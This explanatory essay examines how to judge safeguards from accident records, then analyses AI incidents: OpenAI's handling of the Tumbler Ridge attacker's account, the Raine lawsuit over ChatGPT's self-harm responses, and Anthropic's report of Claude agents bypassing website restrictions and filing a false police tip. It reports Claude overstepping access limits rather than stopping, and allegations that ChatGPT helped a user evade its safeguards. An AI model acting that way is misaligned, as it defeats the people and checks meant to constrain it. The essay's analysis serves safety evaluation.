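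Three accidents also cannot show which type of break is most common. Investigators may find it easier to trace a stuck valve than a pilot's reasoning, and some accidents attract far more attention than others. Engineers who need a failure rate have to count the times a safeguard was needed as well as the accidents, or estimate the rate from the failures of individual parts and people. A 1974 study of US reactors took the second approach. According to the President's Commission, the study's estimates implied that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected by then, since US plants had already run for more than 400 reactor-years.

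Studying only accidents also makes it harder to identify causes. One controller was working alone at the time of the collision, but Zurich's managers had tolerated this arrangement on quiet nights for years, and most of those nights ended safely. To estimate how much it raised the risk, researchers would need to compare near misses on nights with one controller and nights with two, allowing for differences in traffic. The accident report still gives a good reason to staff both workstations, because it describes in detail how a second controller could have helped.

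Near-miss reports fill part of the gap, since they include cases in which luck or another safeguard prevented the harm. Davis-Besse and the Japanese encounter both revealed a dangerous weakness before it killed people or wrecked a reactor. But people have to notice a near miss and choose to report it, so these records are also incomplete. A valve that sticks for a few seconds and then closes may go unreported unless an instrument records its position every time.

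## AI incidents in which a safeguard fired and harm followed

When harm follows someone's use of an AI system, the evidence is in a company's files, whereas accident investigators can often recover a flight recorder or take a valve apart. The public learns about that evidence mainly from company statements, lawsuits and news reports. Most of these come from people with a position to defend, so readers need to know whether a statement is an allegation, a defence or an official finding.

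OpenAI's safeguards triggered before a shooting in Canada and before the death of a teenager in California. In a group of incidents at Anthropic, AI agents got round restrictions on real websites. The agents did little damage, partly because another organisation's safeguard worked.

### Tumbler Ridge: a banned user who came back

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, two of the victims were the attacker's relatives, and the other six were students and an educator at the local secondary school.

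O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's part in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack:

| Safeguard | What it was meant to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Find accounts that might break OpenAI's rules | It detected the account. |
| Human review | Decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police | Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI found a violation but no sufficient reason to tell the police. |
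| Ban | Close the account | OpenAI closed it in June 2025. |
| Referral | Tell the police about credible and imminent plans for violence | OpenAI made no referral. |
| Detection of returning users | Find banned people who open new accounts | It missed the user's second account. |

OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. The ban worked as designed, since the user could no longer use the first account, but it failed if its purpose was to stop a dangerous person from using ChatGPT. In the terms used for the engineering accidents, its effect was too weak. A monthly count of banned accounts would still include it as a success.

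Until OpenAI decided whether to refer the account to the police, each step required follow-up by a person or team inside the company. The police could not act on an account they did not know about. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral. OpenAI says it did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" in the conversations. O'Leary also stresses the privacy of the vast majority of users, who have no violent plans.

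People injured in the attack and families of the victims give a different account in court. According to Michigan Public (2026), plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in April accused OpenAI of negligence and of failing to report the user. In later complaints, described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them.

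The right fix depends on which account is true. If the reviewers applied the threshold correctly, the threshold was the problem. If managers overruled a recommendation to call the police, changing the threshold might not help, because managers could overrule the next recommendation too. The reviewers' written recommendation, if one exists, would be better evidence of which happened than detection statistics.

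### Whether a referral would have helped

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had to find grounds to act, and their action would have had to make a difference more than seven months later:

P(attack prevented) = P(referral) × P(police act given referral) × P(action prevents the attack given that police act)

OpenAI's decision reduced the first term to zero. If the other two were 50% and 30%, figures invented here for illustration, a referral would have had a 15% chance of preventing the attack. That chance would clearly have justified a referral, but it would be far from enough to show that a referral would have saved eight lives. A real estimate would need evidence from police about what they knew and what the law allowed them to do.

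O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds its automated systems use.

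O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if it discovered it today. This is weak evidence that the criteria work, since the company already knew what the user had gone on to do. In a fairer test, reviewers who don't know the outcomes would apply the criteria to conversations from people who later committed violence and from many who did not, with identifying details removed.

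OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so that work started before the attack. O'Leary does not say when the new criteria took effect or whether OpenAI applied them to accounts it had already banned. If they were in force before February, reviewing old cases under them might have led to a referral before the attack.

Looser criteria also lead to more reports about people who would not have hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts in a year, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule produces 50 referrals to police, including one of the five. A looser rule produces 1,000 referrals, including four of the five. The looser rule finds three more attackers but also refers 947 more people who would not have attacked anyone. Some of those people may need help, and others may be writing crime fiction.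 Whether the looser rule is better depends heavily on what police do with a report, which OpenAI can't learn from its own records.

Later news reports raise doubts about ChatGPT's replies as well as the referral. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an American journalist's finding that the chatbot had taught the user to get round its safeguards. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered another media report alleging that ChatGPT had given advice about weapons and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If any of this happened after June 2025, the ban did not interrupt the behaviour for long.

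In response to these reports, British Columbia's attorney general has asked for federal law to hold AI companies accountable (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026), and the province has also considered suing OpenAI. But by early December 2026, no official body appeared to have published a finding on whether OpenAI should have made the referral or what a referral would have achieved.

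### Raine v. OpenAI: flagged messages and suggestions of help

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Both sides say the safeguards central to the case activated many times.

OpenAI had changed what those safeguards were supposed to do. TIME reports that OpenAI's guidelines in July 2022 required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI instructed it instead to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. A flat refusal may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, which is a sensible reason for the newer rule. But the rule makes it much harder to check whether the safeguard triggered, because software can easily find a refusal, while somebody has to read a long conversation to judge whether the chatbot kept it safe.

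Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out the family's allegations. Claims Journal (2025) and *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* report the answer OpenAI filed in November 2025.

| | The family's allegation | OpenAI's defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Activation** | OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. | ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. |
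| **What followed** | OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, and ChatGPT gave harmful information and encouragement. | Adam did not heed warnings and tried to get round the safeguards. |
| **Cause of death** | OpenAI's design choices led to it. | ChatGPT did not cause it, and Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot. |

Even if the counts of 377 flags and 100 suggestions of help are both correct, they don't show how ChatGPT responded to any particular flagged message. If there were exactly 100 suggestions and each answered a different flagged message, the other 277 flagged messages received no suggestion of help. A reply that suggests a hotline can also contain something harmful, much as an AI agent can refuse in words while causing harm through its tool calls. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT mixed supportive words with dangerous information.

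The lawyers count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, but these counts don't settle the matter either. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so ChatGPT's total could include many of the suggestions OpenAI cites in its defence. A useful record would pair each flagged message with the full reply and what Adam wrote next, though it still would not show everything he did away from the screen.

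The lawyers argue that OpenAI could stop conversations about self-harm, because it already stopped those in which users asked for copyrighted text, but chose not to. If they are right, the moderation system resembled the operators' checks that Chambers described, which covered detection but not the decision or the action, so it could flag messages correctly without protecting anyone.

A high total of flags also doesn't show that the detector worked when it mattered most. According to the complaint, the last image Adam sent, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Flags had risen from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. A system that monitored the whole account could have detected that trend despite the wrong score on the final image.

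### A perfect score on single questions

The lawyers also argue that OpenAI's tests gave a false picture of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They infer from a document OpenAI published in August 2025 that the company had tested GPT-4o with one question at a time, and that the model had scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. In tests with multi-turn conversations, it scored 73.5%. Both scores measure how the model replied, not whether anyone came to harm. The multi-turn tests were closer to how Adam used the model, but test designers may choose difficult conversations, so the lower score may not match the rate ordinary users experience.

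The complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Even if they did not, a longer conversation would give them more chances to fail, just as a long list of permission rules probably contains a gap. If a chatbot responds safely to 99% of dangerous messages, and each reply is independent, it has a 98% chance of giving at least one unsafe reply to 377 such messages. To keep that chance below 5%, it could fail on no more than about 1 message in 7,350. One unsafe reply will not usually lead to a death, but a 99% score on separate questions is little evidence of how safe someone is after months of conversation.

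Having a person examine every flag would be very difficult for OpenAI in practice. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to a filing included with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 1 million people. Reviewing each case for five minutes would take about 2,200 full-time staff. OpenAI could still review accounts with many high-confidence flags in the same month, or automatically change how the chatbot responds to them.

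### The dispute over cause

Adam's earlier risk factors, which OpenAI has pointed to, bear on how likely he was to die without ever using a chatbot. They don't show that the chatbot added no risk. If a person's risk of dying is 2% without a chatbot and 4% with one, the chatbot has doubled the risk, and nobody could tell from one death whether it would have happened anyway. Researchers could estimate such an effect across many users, but a court deciding about one person will rely on the conversations, witnesses and expert opinion.

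No court has yet made that decision. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California joined the Raines' case with 11 others over the objections of Adam's father, and paused them all until a judge was assigned to lead the proceedings. OpenAI had supported joining the cases. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the number of lawsuits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the cases might take years. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that on December 1 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

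### Claude's workarounds and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around limits on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

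Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that, in most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

When an agent makes a new plan after a safeguard blocks it, protection is still needed. The website's restriction was designed to stop one kind of request, so the agent would stay out only if Claude treated the denial as a reason to stop or Anthropic's software ended the task. A record of denied requests cannot show whether either happened. Anthropic would need to check what the agent had obtained or changed, by any route, by the end of the task.

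Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this behaviour less likely. Evaluators could test the change by giving the new model tasks it can complete only by breaking a restriction, and counting how often it stops. They would also need tasks with a permitted alternative, to catch a model that gives up at every obstacle.

An outcome can also be better than the developer's safeguards would suggest. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

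The developer's safeguards did not prevent the submission. The tip did not waste detectives' time because some process marked it as spam, so the low impact is evidence about the police website rather than about Claude. It is also evidence from only one tip. If the website caught 90% of false tips, about two out of 20 would still reach investigators.

Anthropic took about two months to detect the incident. It told the police, who had not known about it, on October 7, 81 days after it happened. The police were unlikely to look through their spam for an AI company's mistake, and Anthropic's records could show that Claude had submitted a form but not what happened to it. Establishing the outcome required both sets of records. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police's complaint about the delay.

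Anthropic took two months to notice one false submission, so it may have missed others, and "minimal impact" describes only the cases it has identified. Still, Anthropic looked for these cases, told the agencies concerned and published a report. Without that work, the false tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder and not been counted as an AI incident.

### What a provider can answer for

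OpenAI's answer to the Raines partly blames other people's failure to respond to Adam's distress. Whatever the merits of that defense in this case, it is reasonable to object that providers can't control everything that happens after a safeguard fires. A user may not call the hotline a chatbot suggests, and the police may not act on a threat a company reports. If providers had to guarantee the outcome, they might monitor users far more closely or refuse to discuss difficult subjects at all, and both could hurt people who need help.

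The objection limits both what a provider must do and what it can claim. If a company cannot answer for later steps, its safety claim can cover only what it has evidence for.

| Activation | What it supports | What a wider claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| A company bans an account. | The user cannot use that account. | A search for new accounts, to show that the user has not returned |
| Software flags a message. | The software recognised a possible danger. | A record of what somebody did about each flag |
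| A chatbot suggests a hotline. | The user received the suggestion. | Follow-up with users who agree to it, to show that they got help |
| A website denies an agent's request. | That request failed. | A check of what the agent obtained in other ways |

A provider that advertises hotline suggestions can honestly limit its claims to the middle column. But if it describes its product as safe, it is making a claim about the right-hand column, and it cannot retreat to the narrower claim when someone is hurt.

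The objection is fair about the decisions of police, relatives and users, but the provider also controlled much of what happened after the safeguards fired. OpenAI decided whether to refer the Tumbler Ridge account, and it ran the system that missed the second account. ChatGPT suggested that Adam seek help, and it also wrote the next reply.

When someone else has to act on a warning, the provider can at least make sure it arrives. OpenAI's promised contacts with Canadian police may help with this if the company also records when officers receive a report and whether they can identify the person it concerns. The dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts shows that providers need to check even whether a warning was delivered.

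A court ruling on legal responsibility would not show how often a safeguard prevents harm. A court could decide that OpenAI did not cause a death because the evidence about one person was too uncertain, or it could hold a company responsible for one terrible failure of a safeguard that usually prevents harm.
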